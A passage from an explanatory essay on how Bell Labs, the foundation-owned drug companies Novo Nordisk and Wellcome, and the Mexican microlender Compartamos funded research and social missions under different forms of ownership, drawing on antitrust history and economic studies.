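AT&T also had an ordinary financial reason to go slowly. Butler (2010), who co-wrote a history of Western Electric, reported that in the 1950s an AT&T product typically lasted about 20 years. Suppose the company buys a switch for $1 million and spreads the cost evenly over 20 years. If a better switch appears after five years, the company still has $750,000 to recover on the old one, so it prefers to wait. A new competitor has no such cost to recover. By 1996, under competition, a product typically lasted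 about six months.

Wu's list of technologies that AT&T suppressed or failed to market for fear of their effects includes fiber optics and mobile telephones, but the charge is less convincing for these two. A Bell Labs executive told the California regulator in 1978 that the lasers for optical cables had lasted an average of only 10,000 hours two years earlier. Researchers had since found the cause of the failures and raised the average to a million hours, but the network needed about 10 million. AT&T's caution was partly good engineering, because the system had to work day and night for decades. Gertner points out that mobile telephones faced formidable regulatory and technical hurdles. Magnetic tape remains the clearest case of suppression, because AT&T recorded its reason in its own memoranda.

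### The 1956 decree

In January 1949 the US government sued to separate Western Electric from AT&T and split it into three competing companies. It accused AT&T of shutting rivals out of the telephone equipment market, partly by refusing to license patents. The Department of Defense, which relied on Bell Labs for weapons research, argued that a break-up would harm national security. The case ended in January 1956 with a consent decree, a court-enforced settlement. AT&T kept Western Electric but had to stay out of any business other than telecommunications. It also had to license its existing patents without charge, except to three large companies that already had exchange agreements with it. Later patents had to be licensed at reasonable royalties.

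The decree made 7,820 patents, or 1.3 percent of all US patents then in force, free for anyone to use. Watzinger and colleagues used the decree to study whether a dominant company's patents hold back other inventors. A new patent must cite the earlier patents it builds on, so citations give a rough count of follow-on inventions. The researchers matched 4,533 Bell patents published before 1949 with 70,180 patents from other owners. Each matched patent came from the same year and technical class as a Bell patent and had the same number of citations before 1949. They then tracked the citations that both groups received from other companies.

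Until 1954 citations to the Bell patents and the comparison patents moved together. In 1955, the year after AT&T offered in settlement talks to license all its patents at reasonable royalties, citations to the Bell patents rose above those to the comparison patents. The gap closed around 1960, when the average Bell patent in the sample expired. Over the first five years the increase was 17 percent, or about 1,000 citations. More than two-thirds of it came from young and small companies and individual inventors, who cited Bell patents 32 percent more often, compared with about 6 percent for large, old companies. Companies that gained nothing from the decree did not start citing Bell patents more often, which makes it less likely that some other event caused the rise.

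No gain appeared in telecommunications equipment, the one field that the government had sued to open. In the published version of the study, Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues (2020) also found a lasting increase in innovation only outside telecommunications. Their explanation is persuasive. A rival could now copy a Bell telephone for free, but it had almost no one to sell to, because the local Bell companies still bought from Western Electric and refused to connect anyone else's telephones. In other fields, AT&T could not control the market. Gordon Moore, a co-founder of the chip maker Intel, credited the antitrust suit with letting the commercial semiconductor industry "really get started".

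Citations are an imperfect measure, since patent examiners add some of them and many useful products never lead to a patent. Still, the pattern is clear enough to conclude that much of the public benefit from Bell research came from sharing that the government imposed on AT&T. Sharing did little damage to the Labs. AT&T's own follow-on inventions fell, but by less than other companies' rose. Watzinger and colleagues think rate regulation explains this, because AT&T never depended on royalties to recover its research costs. A company that relied on royalties would probably have cut its research much more.

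### The break-up

Complaints about AT&T's treatment of rivals continued, and in 1974 the Department of Justice sued again. It accused AT&T of refusing to connect competitors' long-distance services and equipment to its local networks, and of steering the local companies' purchases to Western Electric. In January 1982 AT&T agreed to give up the local companies, which became seven independent regional companies on 1 January 1984. They took about $115 billion of assets, three-quarters of the Bell System's total, according to American Heritage's *Breaking Connection*. AT&T kept long-distance calls, Western Electric and Bell Labs.

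The break-up cut the Labs off from the local companies' fees. The encyclopedia entry *Bell Labs* explains that the regional companies' research money went to their own new laboratory, Bellcore, and that Western Electric now had to support Bell Labs by itself. Tanenbaum had warned about this. The regional companies could also buy equipment from anyone. *The Breakup of the Bell System and its Impact on US Innovation* (Watzinger and Schnitzer, 2022) reports that Western Electric's share of the former Bell companies' equipment purchases fell from 92 percent in 1982 to 58 percent in 1986.

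Bellcore shows that sharing the cost of a laboratory works badly once its funders compete with each other. Hoke reported in *Bellcore May Find New Life After Sale* that the seven companies had become less willing to use their shared research center because of growing competition, and they put it up for sale.

Innovation in telecommunications rose overall after the break-up. Watzinger and Schnitzer compared patents in technologies where Bell had been active with patents in similar technologies where it had not. After the break-up, US inventors filed 19 percent more patents a year in the Bell fields, or about 1,065 more. The true percentage probably lies between 7 and 31. AT&T and the other successor companies filed about 24 percent fewer patents than they otherwise would have, but their number of top inventions did not fall. Research spending in the industry also rose, so the extra patents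 were probably not just a change in filing habits.

These results weaken the common view that the break-up sacrificed innovation, but the period studied ends in 1990, only six years after the local companies left. Patents are also a poor measure of basic science. Shannon's theory mattered far more than most patents, and a decline in work of that kind could take decades to show up in a count of inventions.

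### Lucent, Alcatel and Nokia

Basic research continued after AT&T's breakup in 1984. *Inside Bell Labs* (Begley, 1988) found that researchers had never felt freer, although some laboratory heads and a former manager saw major changes. One shareholder had demanded to know why AT&T was paying a scientist to study ants in Brazil when the money could go to dividends. Under the monopoly, AT&T could have answered that customers were covering much of the cost, but after the breakup the money came more directly out of profits.

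In September 1995 AT&T announced that it would split into three companies. The Los Angeles Times' *AT&T Breakup II* (1995) reported that most of Bell Labs would go to the equipment company, which became Lucent Technologies the next year. Lucent encouraged researchers to commercialize their work, and by mid-1998 it had funded nine start-ups based on Bell Labs inventions, according to MIT Technology Review's *Bell Labs Is Dead, Long Live Bell Labs*. The French company Alcatel merged with Lucent in December 2006, and Bell Labs now belongs to the Finnish network supplier Nokia.

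| Year | People | What the figure counts |
|---|---|---|
| 1950 | 6,000 | All staff |
| Late 1960s | about 15,000 | All staff |
| 1982 | more than 25,000 | All staff |
| 1995 | 6,500 | Scientists |
| Early 2007 | 650 to 700 | Research, technology development and commercialization |

The counts for 1995 and 2007 use narrower definitions than the earlier ones, so the table exaggerates the fall in research. A better comparison covers only the physical sciences, the field behind most of the Nobel Prizes. Physics Today's *Bell Labs parent merges into communications giant* (2007) reported about 100 researchers left in that field, down from perhaps 400, or twice that by some estimates. Louis Brus, a chemist who had left for Columbia University, called basic physical science at Bell Labs "small potatoes" that no longer affected whether the company succeeded. Rod Alferness, then head of research,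 replied in effect that good work continued in areas that mattered to communications.

### Why basic research declined

Many former employees blame the break-up for the Labs' decline. Anthony Tyson, an astrophysicist who spent 37 years at Bell Labs, told Physics Today that the Labs produced its science because a monopoly owned it, and that the Labs had declined continuously since 1984. The sequence of events fits this explanation. The local companies' fees ended at once, Western Electric lost a third of its captive market within four years, and researchers then had to justify work by what it would earn. According to Riordan, research without a payoff within several years became increasingly hard to defend.

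But AT&T might have lost its monopoly anyway. Hackaday's *What Would It Take To Recreate Bell Labs?*, which summarizes an argument by the writer Brian Potter, suggests that the company could have faced stiff competition by the 1990s without any court order. Transistors and other Bell inventions had made telecommunications much easier to enter. If so, the break-up hastened a decline in funding that was already likely. This is hard to test, because regulators and AT&T's control of local networks limited how far its rivals could grow in the 1970s.

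Other companies' laboratories also declined, although no court had broken those companies up. Riordan attributes this to similar pressures, since the other leading laboratories, at General Electric and IBM, had also been funded by monopolies or near-monopolies. Their decline suggests that the court case alone was not responsible, but it supports the broader view that long-term corporate research depended on income that competitors couldn't take away.

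Another possible explanation involves universities and start-ups. Kornberg (2021) argues in *The Bell System* that companies have shifted their spending from research to development, while new laws have encouraged academics to leave universities and commercialize their work. Scientists with good ideas could also start companies. Shockley left Bell Labs in the 1950s to start one with another firm's backing, and when Moore and Robert Noyce founded Intel, they deliberately put research inside the production units instead of in a separate laboratory. Yet Bell Labs grew from about 15,000 people to 25,000 while semiconductor start-ups were spreading. Start-ups took some of its talent and much of the commercial benefit of its ideas, but they did not cause it to shrink while its income was secure.

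Lost income doesn't fully explain the decline either, because it continued while Lucent was rich. Lucent's shares rose 430 percent in roughly its first two years. But Lucent had less to gain from a discovery than AT&T had. When the Bell System was whole, AT&T benefited if a better material reduced costs anywhere in the system, whether in the factory, the long-distance lines or millions of homes. Lucent benefited only if the discovery improved equipment that it sold, and only until a competitor caught up. Losing the captive customer therefore took away both Bell Labs' income and much of its owner's reason to fund it.

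AT&T funded research from its own monopoly, whereas Mozilla depends on payments from another company's monopoly. Google's ownership of DeepMind, an AI laboratory, is the nearest modern parallel to AT&T's ownership of Bell Labs. Proposals for a new Bell Labs appear regularly, though Distressed Scientists' *The Next Bell Labs* doubts that a single dominant laboratory will return. Butler points to a more modest model from the chip industry, in which competing companies jointly pay universities for early-stage research and every member may use the results royalty-free. Unlike the Bell System, such a group can't fund its research by charging every household with a telephone.

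## Novo Nordisk and Wellcome: drug companies owned by foundations

A patent gives a drug company a smaller version of the monopoly that paid for Bell Labs. For about twenty years nobody else may sell the drug, patients keep buying it even in a recession, and the profit can pay for the search for the next one. Novo Nordisk, a Danish company that makes insulin and the weight-loss drug Wegovy, has relied on this kind of income while a charitable foundation controlled it. So did Wellcome, a British company that discovered AZT, the first drug active against HIV. As drug companies merged in the 1990s, both foundations had to decide whether to sell, and only Wellcome's did.

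### A foundation with a board and no owners

A Danish founder can irrevocably give a company to an enterprise foundation instead of selling it or leaving it to heirs. The foundation has a board but no owners, and the board usually chooses its new members. Directors get no shares, only a fixed fee, which averaged about $13,000 a year in the 2000s. A state regulator checks that they obey the law and the founder's charter but can't overrule their business decisions. *The Governance of Foundation-Owned Firms* (Hansmann and Thomsen, 2018) reports that such foundations control a quarter of Denmark's 100 largest companies.

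Danish law allows a foundation to exist simply to keep a company going, so charity often comes second. The Hempel Foundation's charter, which Hansmann and Thomsen call typical, requires the directors to secure the companies first and to support good causes from the remaining profit. The US, by contrast, has heavily taxed most private foundations that hold more than 20 percent of a company since 1969, partly because Congress feared that their managers would look after the business and neglect the charity.

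Novo Nordisk began as two rival companies, which had foundation owners from the 1920s and merged under a single foundation in 1989, according to *Novo Nordisk and Foundation Ownership*. The Novo Nordisk Foundation holds its shares through Novo Holdings, a company it owns outright. Novo Holdings owns all of Novo Nordisk's A shares, which carry ten votes each and do not trade. The B shares carry one vote each and trade publicly on the Copenhagen stock exchange.

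At the end of 2024, Novo Holdings held 28.1 percent of Novo Nordisk's capital and 77.1 percent of its votes, according to the Novo Nordisk Foundation's *Ownership*. These figures imply that about 24 percent of the shares are A shares.

| Holder, per 100 shares | Shares | Votes |
|---|---|---|
| Novo Holdings, A shares | 24 | 240 |
| Novo Holdings, B shares | 4 | 4 |
| Other investors, B shares | 72 | 72 |
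| Total | 100 | 316 |

Novo Holdings therefore has 244 of 316 votes, or 77 percent. The foundation's articles of association oblige it to keep a majority. Under that rule alone, Novo Nordisk could raise a great deal of money by issuing 170 new B shares for every 100 existing shares, and the foundation would still have 244 of 486 votes. But the foundation has also decided to hold at least 25.5 percent of the capital. Unless it bought some of the new shares itself, its stake would fall to that minimum after about 10 new shares for every 100 existing ones.

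The stock exchange sets a market price for Novo Nordisk and lets investors buy and sell its shares, but it can't supply much new money. The company has to fund research from sales, which reached DKK 309 billion (well over $40 billion) in 2025, according to Novo Holdings' *The Novo Group*. It can do this only because it already has patented drugs to sell.

Most of the profit does not go to charity either. Of every 100 kroner that Novo Nordisk pays in dividends, about 28 go to Novo Holdings and 72 to other investors. The foundation has most of the control rights but just over a quarter of the cash-flow rights, the reverse of what the California charities received from Blue Cross.

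A company starting today might find this arrangement hard to copy. In *Foundation Ownership and Firm Performance* (2018), the Copenhagen economist Steen Thomsen writes that large investors have refused for decades to buy newly issued shares with unequal voting rights. He is writing about foundation-owned companies, mostly Danish, and American technology founders have had much less trouble selling such shares.

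### Novo's refusals and Wellcome's sale

By the 1990s Novo Nordisk was short of new diabetes drugs and losing customers to competitors such as Sanofi. Over the next decade or so it considered merging with Bayer, Serono, AkzoNobel, Schering, Johnson & Johnson and Genentech. Eldar and Ørberg, drawing on Kurt Jacobsen's history of the company, write that the foundation would have lost its controlling influence in a sale. The foundation's board refused to give that up without clear evidence that the foundation would be much better off.

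Novo Nordisk kept working on drugs that imitate GLP-1, a gut hormone that triggers the release of insulin and reduces appetite. Several of its early attempts failed. Roche and Eli Lilly dropped similar projects because of severe side effects, including dangerous allergic reactions. Novo's researchers eventually produced liraglutide and then semaglutide, which the company sells as Ozempic for diabetes and Wegovy for obesity. Semaglutide made Novo the largest drug company in Europe.

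Eldar and Ørberg credit the foundation with much of this, because it needed long-term income and employed enough medical experts to judge a risky project. The first reason is sound, since a merger could easily have ended the GLP-1 work. But one success is weak evidence for foundation ownership. If the drugs had failed, the same refusals would now look stubborn. Developing a GLP-1 drug also did not require a foundation. Amylin, a small American company with ordinary shareholders, launched the first one in the United States with Eli Lilly in 2005, about five years before Novo's arrived there.

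The Wellcome Trust, founded in 1936, faced a similar choice and decided the opposite. It funded medical research from the profits of its drug company. By the 1980s its trustees were struggling to serve both the company, which wanted to reinvest in research and compete abroad, and the trust, which needed steady payments for its grants. Nearly all the trust's wealth was also in one business.

The trustees worried about keeping so much of the trust's money in one company. If a trust has all of its £1 billion in one drug company and the company's best-selling drug fails, the trust may lose half its wealth. If it has spread the money evenly over 100 companies, it would lose £5 million from the same failure. The trustees decided that a spread of investments would serve the charity better, and they sold their last shares in Wellcome to the British company Glaxo in March 1995.

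Diversifying has a drawback too. In a general crash, every company in a portfolio loses value at once, and a foundation that owns 1 percent of each can't make any of them pay a dividend, as it could if it controlled the company. Eldar and Ørberg think this explains why foundations keep companies whose customers buy in good times and bad, such as drug makers and brewers. They think Wellcome's trustees sold because the company did not provide stable income. Thomsen counts Wellcome as a well-performing company and says the merger was partly meant to benefit it. Both accounts can be right, because a company that performs well may still be a poor place for a charity to keep all its assets.

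The two foundations also faced different legal limits on selling their companies. British courts and the Charity Commission, which regulates charities, have let trustees sell companies despite earlier commitments to keep them. The articles of Novo's foundation require it to keep control of the company. But Danish regulators have approved sales by other foundations, so a rule like Novo's makes selling difficult but probably not impossible.

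### Which foundation kept its mission

If the mission is to pay for medical research, both foundations kept it. The Wellcome Trust is now one of Europe's largest charities, and its giving no longer depends on drug prices or patent expiries. Novo's foundation awarded about DKK 10 billion in 2024 for scientific, humanitarian and social purposes. Novo Holdings managed €93 billion at the end of 2025, so grants at the 2024 level would come to about 1.4 percent of its assets a year. American law generally requires private foundations to pay out about 5 percent. Novo's foundation could hardly match that rate without selling shares it has promised to keep, because most of its wealth is in the companies it controls.

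If the mission is to make a drug company behave in a certain way, the Wellcome trust gave it up in 1995. Thomsen notes that the Wellcome company produced vaccines for tropical diseases, which affect many people who can pay little. The trust could still fund research into those diseases, but it could no longer decide whether a drug company worked on them. The Blue Cross conversion in California similarly left charities there with the insurer's wealth but no say over whom it insured.

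Novo's foundation kept that power, and its charter sets four tests for the companies it controls. Their products must make a significant difference to how people live and work, others must see them as innovators, they must be among the best in their business, and they must deliver competitive financial results. The companies also commit to improving their social and environmental performance. The charter does not mention what patients should pay for insulin, so a company could charge whatever the market allows and still pass all four tests.

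### Managerial distance

Economists expect foundation-owned companies to do badly because nobody can dismiss the foundation's directors, no bidder can take over the company, and the directors earn the same however the company performs. Henry Hansmann, a law professor at Yale, and Thomsen wanted to know why so many of these companies do well anyway. They compared Danish foundations with one another using data from 2003 to 2008. Organizations and Markets' *Virtual Ownership and Managerial Distance* (2012) reprints the abstract of an early draft covering 121 companies. Later versions cover 113 and then 110.

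At one extreme in their data, the foundation and the company are practically the same thing, with the same directors meeting in the same building. At the other, the foundation has its own board and office and treats the company as one holding among several. Hansmann and Thomsen (2013), in *Managerial Distance and Virtual Ownership*, call the degree of separation "managerial distance". The 2018 version renames it the Foundation Governance Index and gives a foundation one point for each of these features:

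- No more than two people sit on both boards.
- Outside investors own some of the company, and their shares do not trade publicly.
- Outside investors own some of the company, and their shares trade on the stock exchange.
- The foundation owns more than one company.
- The foundation's office has a different address from the company's.
- The charter gives the foundation a general charitable purpose.

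A company's outside shares can't be both listed and unlisted, so the highest score is five.

Each extra point was associated with a return on assets about 1.1 percentage points higher, and the average return was 5 percent. Companies that shared no more than two directors with their foundation earned 6.4 percent, and the others earned 3.8 percent. Some overlap seemed to help, since profits were highest where one or two people sat on both boards and lower where nobody did.

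Hansmann and Thomsen suggest that distance from the company makes a foundation's directors "virtual owners", who judge the managers from outside as the founder would have done. In support of this, they found that the odds of a company changing its chief executive in a given year were 1.6 times higher for each extra point on their measure of distance, and the link seemed stronger when profits were poor.

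But profits can also cause distance. A thriving company can more easily list its shares, pay for a separate office or buy a second business. To check, Hansmann and Thomsen calculated 1998 distance scores for 84 companies. Those scores predicted profits in 2003 to 2008, while 1998 profits did not predict later scores, except that more profitable companies tended to score slightly lower. This makes reverse causation less likely as the whole explanation but, as they acknowledge, does not rule it out, because one year's profit is a noisy measure.

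Another weakness is that the link disappeared when the study compared each company only with itself over time. Scores barely changed in five years, so there was little variation to test. The result therefore depends on comparing different companies, some of which may be better managed for reasons unrelated to the foundation. Only one of the six features had a statistically detectable effect by itself, and that effect was weak, so the study doesn't show which features a founder should adopt.

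The study also measures profit rather than conduct. Distance is supposed to work by making directors focus on the company's earnings. A foundation that wanted its company to give up income to benefit patients might need directors much closer to the business.

### Were these companies strong already?

Thomsen reviewed many studies and found that foundation-owned companies are about as profitable as others. Among the 300 largest Danish companies outside finance, he found no significant difference in returns between foundation-owned companies and the rest over the period 1982–1992. A study of every Danish foundation-owned company from 2000 to 2012 found that their average returns were lower than those of other companies. However, large foundation-owned companies did better than other large companies, while small ones did worse than other small companies.

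They also grow more slowly. In the same period their sales rose by 4.8 percent a year, compared with 6.7 percent at other companies. Over twelve years, those rates add up to growth of about 76 percent and 118 percent. Thomsen attributes part of the gap to foundations' unwillingness to dilute their control or to borrow for acquisitions. In another paper, Thomsen found that these companies replace managers less often, borrow less and survive longer. Slow growth may be acceptable to someone who wants a company to last, but it is a much greater disadvantage in an industry where the company that spends most tends to win.

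High returns can even be a symptom of having too little capital, a possibility Hansmann and Thomsen raise themselves. Suppose three projects are available that cost DKK 100 million each and return DKK 20 million, 12 million and 8 million a year, and that capital costs 7 percent. A company with plenty of capital does all three and earns 13.3 percent on its assets. A foundation-owned company that can afford only the best one earns 20 percent and looks better run. After the cost of capital, though, the first company makes DKK 19 million a year and the second only 13 million.

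They also point out that founders seldom set up a permanent foundation to own a failing business. The companies that pass to foundations are probably better than average at the time, and their later success may reflect that. They reply that the typical company in their sample had belonged to its foundation for more than fifty years, long enough for an early advantage to fade. Schröder and Thomsen (2025), in *Foundation Ownership and Financial Performance*, make the same argument about a worldwide sample of 296 listed companies, 97 of them foundation-owned. In that sample, foundation-owned companies earned returns on assets 2.4 to 2.8 percentage points higher than similar companies. Danish foundations, including Carlsberg's and Lundbeck's, helped to pay for the research, and Thomsen has also had a grant from Novo's foundation.

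The reply is reasonable but incomplete. Besides a good year's profits, a founder can pass on brands, research teams and management habits that last for decades, and the foundation may only be preserving them. Companies also leave the sample when a foundation sells them, as the Wellcome Trust did with Wellcome. Among ordinary Danish companies, foreign buyers buy some of the most profitable, which makes the remaining ones look worse by comparison.

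A better test is to follow companies as they change hands. Thomsen's review describes a study that compared companies switching to foundation ownership with similar companies that did not switch, and found no significant difference in performance afterwards. If foundation ownership made companies much better or much worse, the study should have shown some sign of it.

Denmark's savings banks suggest that foundation ownership works less well when the company starts out weaker. A 1988 law let cooperative savings associations become companies under new foundations, and only six of the 17 that did so survived to 2009. Hansmann and Thomsen suspect this was because the directors had no admired founder to live up to. The law had also required most of a foundation's directors to sit on the bank's board. Overall, the evidence suggests that a foundation can hold a strong company for a very long time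 without damaging its profits, but can't make a weak company strong.

### Insulin prices and withdrawn drugs

Eldar and Ørberg classify Novo Nordisk as a business that a nonprofit owns for income, so they expect it to maximize its cash flow much as its competitors do. Foundation owners may look further ahead than other shareholders, but they still seek financial returns.

Novo's record on insulin in the United States fits this view. A US Senate investigation in 2021 found that Novo and Sanofi had raised the list prices of their long-acting insulins in step with each other. In March 2023 Novo announced price cuts of up to 75 percent, two weeks after Eli Lilly had announced similar cuts and two days before Sanofi did. The three companies had different kinds of owner, but a change in federal law was about to make all of them owe larger Medicaid rebates if they kept list prices high.

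Novo has also withdrawn insulin from sale. In 2010, when the Greek government ordered price cuts of about a quarter, Novo stopped supplying its most modern insulins there for a time, saying it would have to sell them at a loss. In late 2023 it announced that it would stop selling Levemir, a long-acting insulin, in the United States. It cited limited manufacturing capacity and insurers dropping the drug, and said patients had alternatives. Levemir's lower price took effect in January 2024, and Novo began withdrawing the pens that April. An ordinary drug company might well have made the same decisions for the same reasons, and the foundation did not use its 77 percent of the votes to prevent them.

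There is evidence on the other side. Novo caps the price of basic human insulin in dozens of poorer countries. Schröder and Thomsen found foundation-owned companies more likely than others to publish a purpose beyond profit, and they quote Novo's, which is to "drive change to defeat diabetes". In IE University's *How Foundation Ownership Drives Sustainable Success*, Schröder's co-author reports that such companies score 7.7 to 8.3 percentage points higher on environmental, social and governance ratings across 28 countries. However, a purpose is easy to publish, and general ratings may miss whether a drug is affordable and still on sale, which matters most to patients.

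The evidence on jobs is a little better. Foundation-owned companies cut fewer staff than similar companies in the 2008 financial crisis, although the estimate was not statistically strong. Novo, however, announced about 9,000 job cuts in September 2025 after its growth slowed, more than a tenth of its workforce.

Eldar and Ørberg's view therefore holds up well for Novo on prices and product withdrawals. But the foundation has done what it undertook to do, which was to give the company a stable base and to fund science. Its charter never promised cheap insulin, so this record doesn't mean the foundation failed in its mission.

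### The foundation replaces the board

In 2025 Novo's foundation showed that it would use its votes to change the company's board. Eli Lilly had overtaken Novo in the American market for weight-loss drugs, and telehealth companies were selling cheaper copies of Wegovy. In May Novo announced that its chief executive, Lars Fruergaard Jørgensen, would leave. In October the chairman, Helge Lund, and six other directors said they would leave after failing to agree with the foundation on how far to change the board.

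The foundation's chairman, Lars Rebien Sørensen, replaced Lund in November. Sørensen had been Novo's chief executive when it left the Greek market in 2010. Insider.gr's *Η Νovo Nordisk ενισχύει το Δ.Σ της με δυο βετεράνους της φαρμακοβιομηχανίας* reports that he complained the old board had reacted too slowly to problems in the United States.

Until then, the foundation had described a more distant relationship. It nominated two directors and said it supported chairs who were independent of it. Novo Holdings still describes an "arm's length structure". Hansmann and Thomsen's index would hardly change, because it counts how many people sit on both boards, regardless of their roles. The shared chairman counts the same as any other shared director, although he now leads both the owner and the company it is supposed to judge.

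Outside investors could do little about it. Norway's state investment fund abstained on Sørensen's appointment in November 2025 and on his re-election in March 2026, citing concerns about shareholder protection (Chopping 2026, *Norwegens Staatsfonds enthält sich bei Wiederwahl von Novo-Chairman*). The fund's 1.6 percent stake at the end of 2025 carried only about half a percent of the votes. Sørensen expects to stay for two to three years.

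Foundations can therefore exercise real control over their companies, and the new board stayed in place, unlike the one that tried to dismiss Sam Altman at OpenAI. But the foundation acted because the company was losing customers and growth. It had made no comparable move over the price of insulin or the withdrawal of Levemir. This contrast is the best available evidence of what the foundation regards as a failure by its company, and it supports Eldar and Ørberg.

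The foundation also bore the risk that Wellcome's trustees had declined to take. In the year to February 2026, Novo's shares lost 49 percent of their value. Sales still grew by 6.4 percent in 2025, so the company had profit from which to pay dividends, as Eldar and Ørberg's theory predicts. Novo Nordisk's *Novo raises full-year outlook on continued GLP-1 momentum* reports that operating profit rose by 27 percent in the third quarter of 2026, before write-downs and other adjustments and at constant exchange rates. But even after raising its forecast, the company expected adjusted sales for the whole of 2026 to be between 2 percent lower and 2 percent higher than in 2025.

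Two of the managers who left Novo are moving to senior posts at Lundbeck, a Danish maker of drugs for brain disorders, and its main owner, the Lundbeck Foundation. Jæger (2026), in *Tidligere Novo-direktør lander ny post*, reported in October that Jørgensen is to chair the company. In November the foundation hired Karsten Munk Knudsen, Novo's departing finance chief, as its chief executive from January 2027, according to B.T.'s *Afgående Novo-direktør skal lede Lundbeckfonden* (2026). Hansmann and Thomsen had raised the possibility that foundation ownership works in Denmark because the business community there is small and its members care what the others think of them. In such a small community, the people who judge one foundation's company may have spent their careers running another's.

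## Compartamos and SKS: lenders to the poor that sold shares

Microfinance provides small loans, and sometimes savings accounts, to people whom ordinary banks turn away. A woman who sells food from a stall might borrow $150 to buy stock, with a group of neighbors promising to cover her payments if she can't. The business needs a steady supply of capital, even without factories or laboratories, because a lender has to fund each new loan before earning anything on it.

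CGAP, a group of aid donors housed at the World Bank, estimated in its 2010 paper *IPO Represents a Critical Transition for Microfinance* that microfinance lenders reached 100 to 150 million people, while 2.7 billion had no access to formal financial services. If a tenth of those 2.7 billion wanted $150 each, lenders would need about $40 billion, far more than donors were offering. Gaps of this size led many people in the field to conclude that they could carry out their mission at full scale only with investors' money, as OpenAI later concluded about paying for compute. Compartamos in Mexico and SKS in India both acted on that conclusion by selling shares.

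### A charity with a high price

Compartamos began in 1990 as a nonprofit lending to poor women, mostly in the countryside. The best account of its finances is CGAP (2007), a paper by Richard Rosenberg for CGAP, a donor group that had given Compartamos $2 million. In its first ten years Compartamos received $4.3 million in grants and very cheap loans.

After Mexico's currency crisis in 1995, inflation rose and Compartamos raised its interest rate above 100 percent a year to cover its costs. When inflation fell, the managers considered lowering the rate but kept it. They had little direct competition, and they wanted to use the profit to reach a million poor women as soon as possible. The charity chose its high rate before it had any shareholders. CGAP thought this defensible because the profit stayed in an organization that had to use it for poor Mexicans.

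In 2000, with about 60,000 borrowers, Compartamos moved its lending into a for-profit finance company, which could borrow commercially much more easily than a charity. The original nonprofit held the largest stake. The other shareholders were ACCION, an American nonprofit that supports microlenders; the International Finance Corporation (IFC), the World Bank's arm for investing in private companies; and managers and private Mexican investors. Together, the shareholders paid about $6 million for their shares. The number of borrowers had previously been growing by 24 percent a year. From 2000 to 2006 it grew by 46 percent a year, to about 616,500.

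### How interest paid for growth

In 2005 Compartamos earned about $88 on every $100 it had out on loan. Customers also paid about 15 percentage points in value-added tax, so borrowing cost them more than 100 percent a year.

| Use of the income, 2005 | Per $100 of loans |
|---|---|
| Staff, branches and other running costs | $36.40 |
| Interest on money Compartamos had borrowed | $13.60 |
| Provision for loans that customers would not repay | $3.40 |
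| Tax | $11.30 |
| Profit | $23.60 |

Compartamos's running costs were high relative to its lending mostly because its loans were small. The Star Tribune reported that it cost Compartamos about $152 a year to serve a client with an average loan of $450, or 34 percent of the loan. The same work on a $5,000 loan would cost 3 percent. Even without any profit or tax, Compartamos would have had to charge more than $53 for every $100 lent.

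Profit helped Compartamos grow because banks and bondholders lend only in proportion to a company's own capital, which absorbs losses first. At the end of 2006 Compartamos had borrowed $1.35 for each dollar of its own capital. Its return on equity (profit as a share of the owners' capital) had averaged more than 53 percent a year since 2000, and it had kept over 80 percent of its profit. At those rates, $100 of capital becomes about $142 after a year, and its loans to customers can grow at the same rate if creditors keep lending in the same proportion.

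If Compartamos had earned a 15 percent return, which was normal for a Mexican bank, its capital would have grown by 12 percent a year. With loans of the same size and no new shareholders, it would have gone from 64,000 borrowers at the end of 2000 to about 127,000 by 2006, a fifth of the actual number. Reaching more borrowers is the strongest argument for the high interest rate, but existing borrowers paid for that growth. CGAP calculated that a 15 percent return would have required income of only about $68 per $100 of loans. On a $440 loan, that is about $80 a year less than Compartamos collected.

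### The 2007 share sale

On 20 April 2007, existing shareholders sold 30 percent of Compartamos on the Mexican stock exchange for about $450 million. LatinFinance reported that the shares sold for 40 pesos each, after investor meetings encouraged the sellers to raise the price range from 28–35 pesos to 36–40. Compartamos issued no new shares, so none of the money went into loans. By contrast, the insurer WellPoint had raised new capital in its 1993 share sale.

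| Holder | Stake before the sale | Proceeds |
|---|---|---|
| Compartamos's original nonprofit | 39.2% | over $100 million |
| ACCION | 18.1% | about $135 million |
| IFC | 10.6% | about $40 million |
| Managers and private Mexican investors | 32.2% | over $150 million |

The sale valued the company at more than $1.5 billion, so the original $6 million had roughly doubled every year for eight years. Private individuals received about a third of the proceeds and still held shares worth about $300 million. CGAP concluded that these individuals had not received aid money, because the grants had gone to nonprofits, which kept the shares they bought with the money. The original nonprofit planned to spend its proceeds on health and nutrition for poor Mexicans, and ACCION planned to support other microlenders.

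A shortage of Mexican shares for foreign funds to buy and a new banking license that would let Compartamos take deposits helped raise the price, but the profits from borrowers mattered most. Buyers paid 27 times the profit for 2006. If Compartamos had charged each of its 616,000 borrowers $10 a year less, its profit after tax would have been about $4.2 million lower and, at the same multiple, the company would have been worth about $113 million less.

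ACCION pointed out that the money from the share sale came from financial markets, not from poor clients. But investors paid so much for the shares because the clients had paid high interest. By the end of 2006, retained profit had funded about 41 percent of Compartamos's assets, and the borrowers who supplied that profit owned no shares.

### Was the high rate necessary?

Muhammad Yunus, who won the Nobel Peace Prize for founding Grameen Bank in Bangladesh, was the best-known critic of Compartamos. NextBillion's *Online Extra* (2007), a reprint from BusinessWeek, quotes him: "Microcredit was created to fight the money lender, not to become the money lender." Grameen charged 20 percent interest. Carlos Danel, one of Compartamos's two chief executives, answered that its rates were appropriate for the service, had fallen by 30 percent in six years, and would fall further as the company became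 more efficient.

Danel and Labarthe defended the company the following year in *A Letter to Our Peers*. They wrote that "economic value is a consequence of social value" and that microfinance contributes most by expanding the market. NextBillion's *Mexican microfinance institution Compartamos breaks silence on IPO* (2008) reports their claim that the sale had helped convince business people that microfinance was "worth pursuing". They also acknowledged that nobody agreed on how much profit was appropriate.

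Yunus's comparison with Grameen overstates the problem, because Compartamos could not have covered its costs at 20 percent. Hiring a loan officer costs far more in Mexico than in Bangladesh, and other Mexican microlenders, including some nonprofits, charged similar rates. But the company's claim that only exceptional profits could have funded its growth is also weak. CGAP noted that after 2000 publicly owned and socially minded funds were competing to invest in the best microlenders. Compartamos could have sold them new shares, or borrowed somewhat more, and charged its customers less.

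The managers refused to issue new shares because that would have diluted the existing holders, and because they wanted ordinary commercial investors so that Mexico's financial sector would treat microfinance as real banking. From the outside, CGAP could not tell how much Compartamos's decisions differed from those of a company that only maximized profit.

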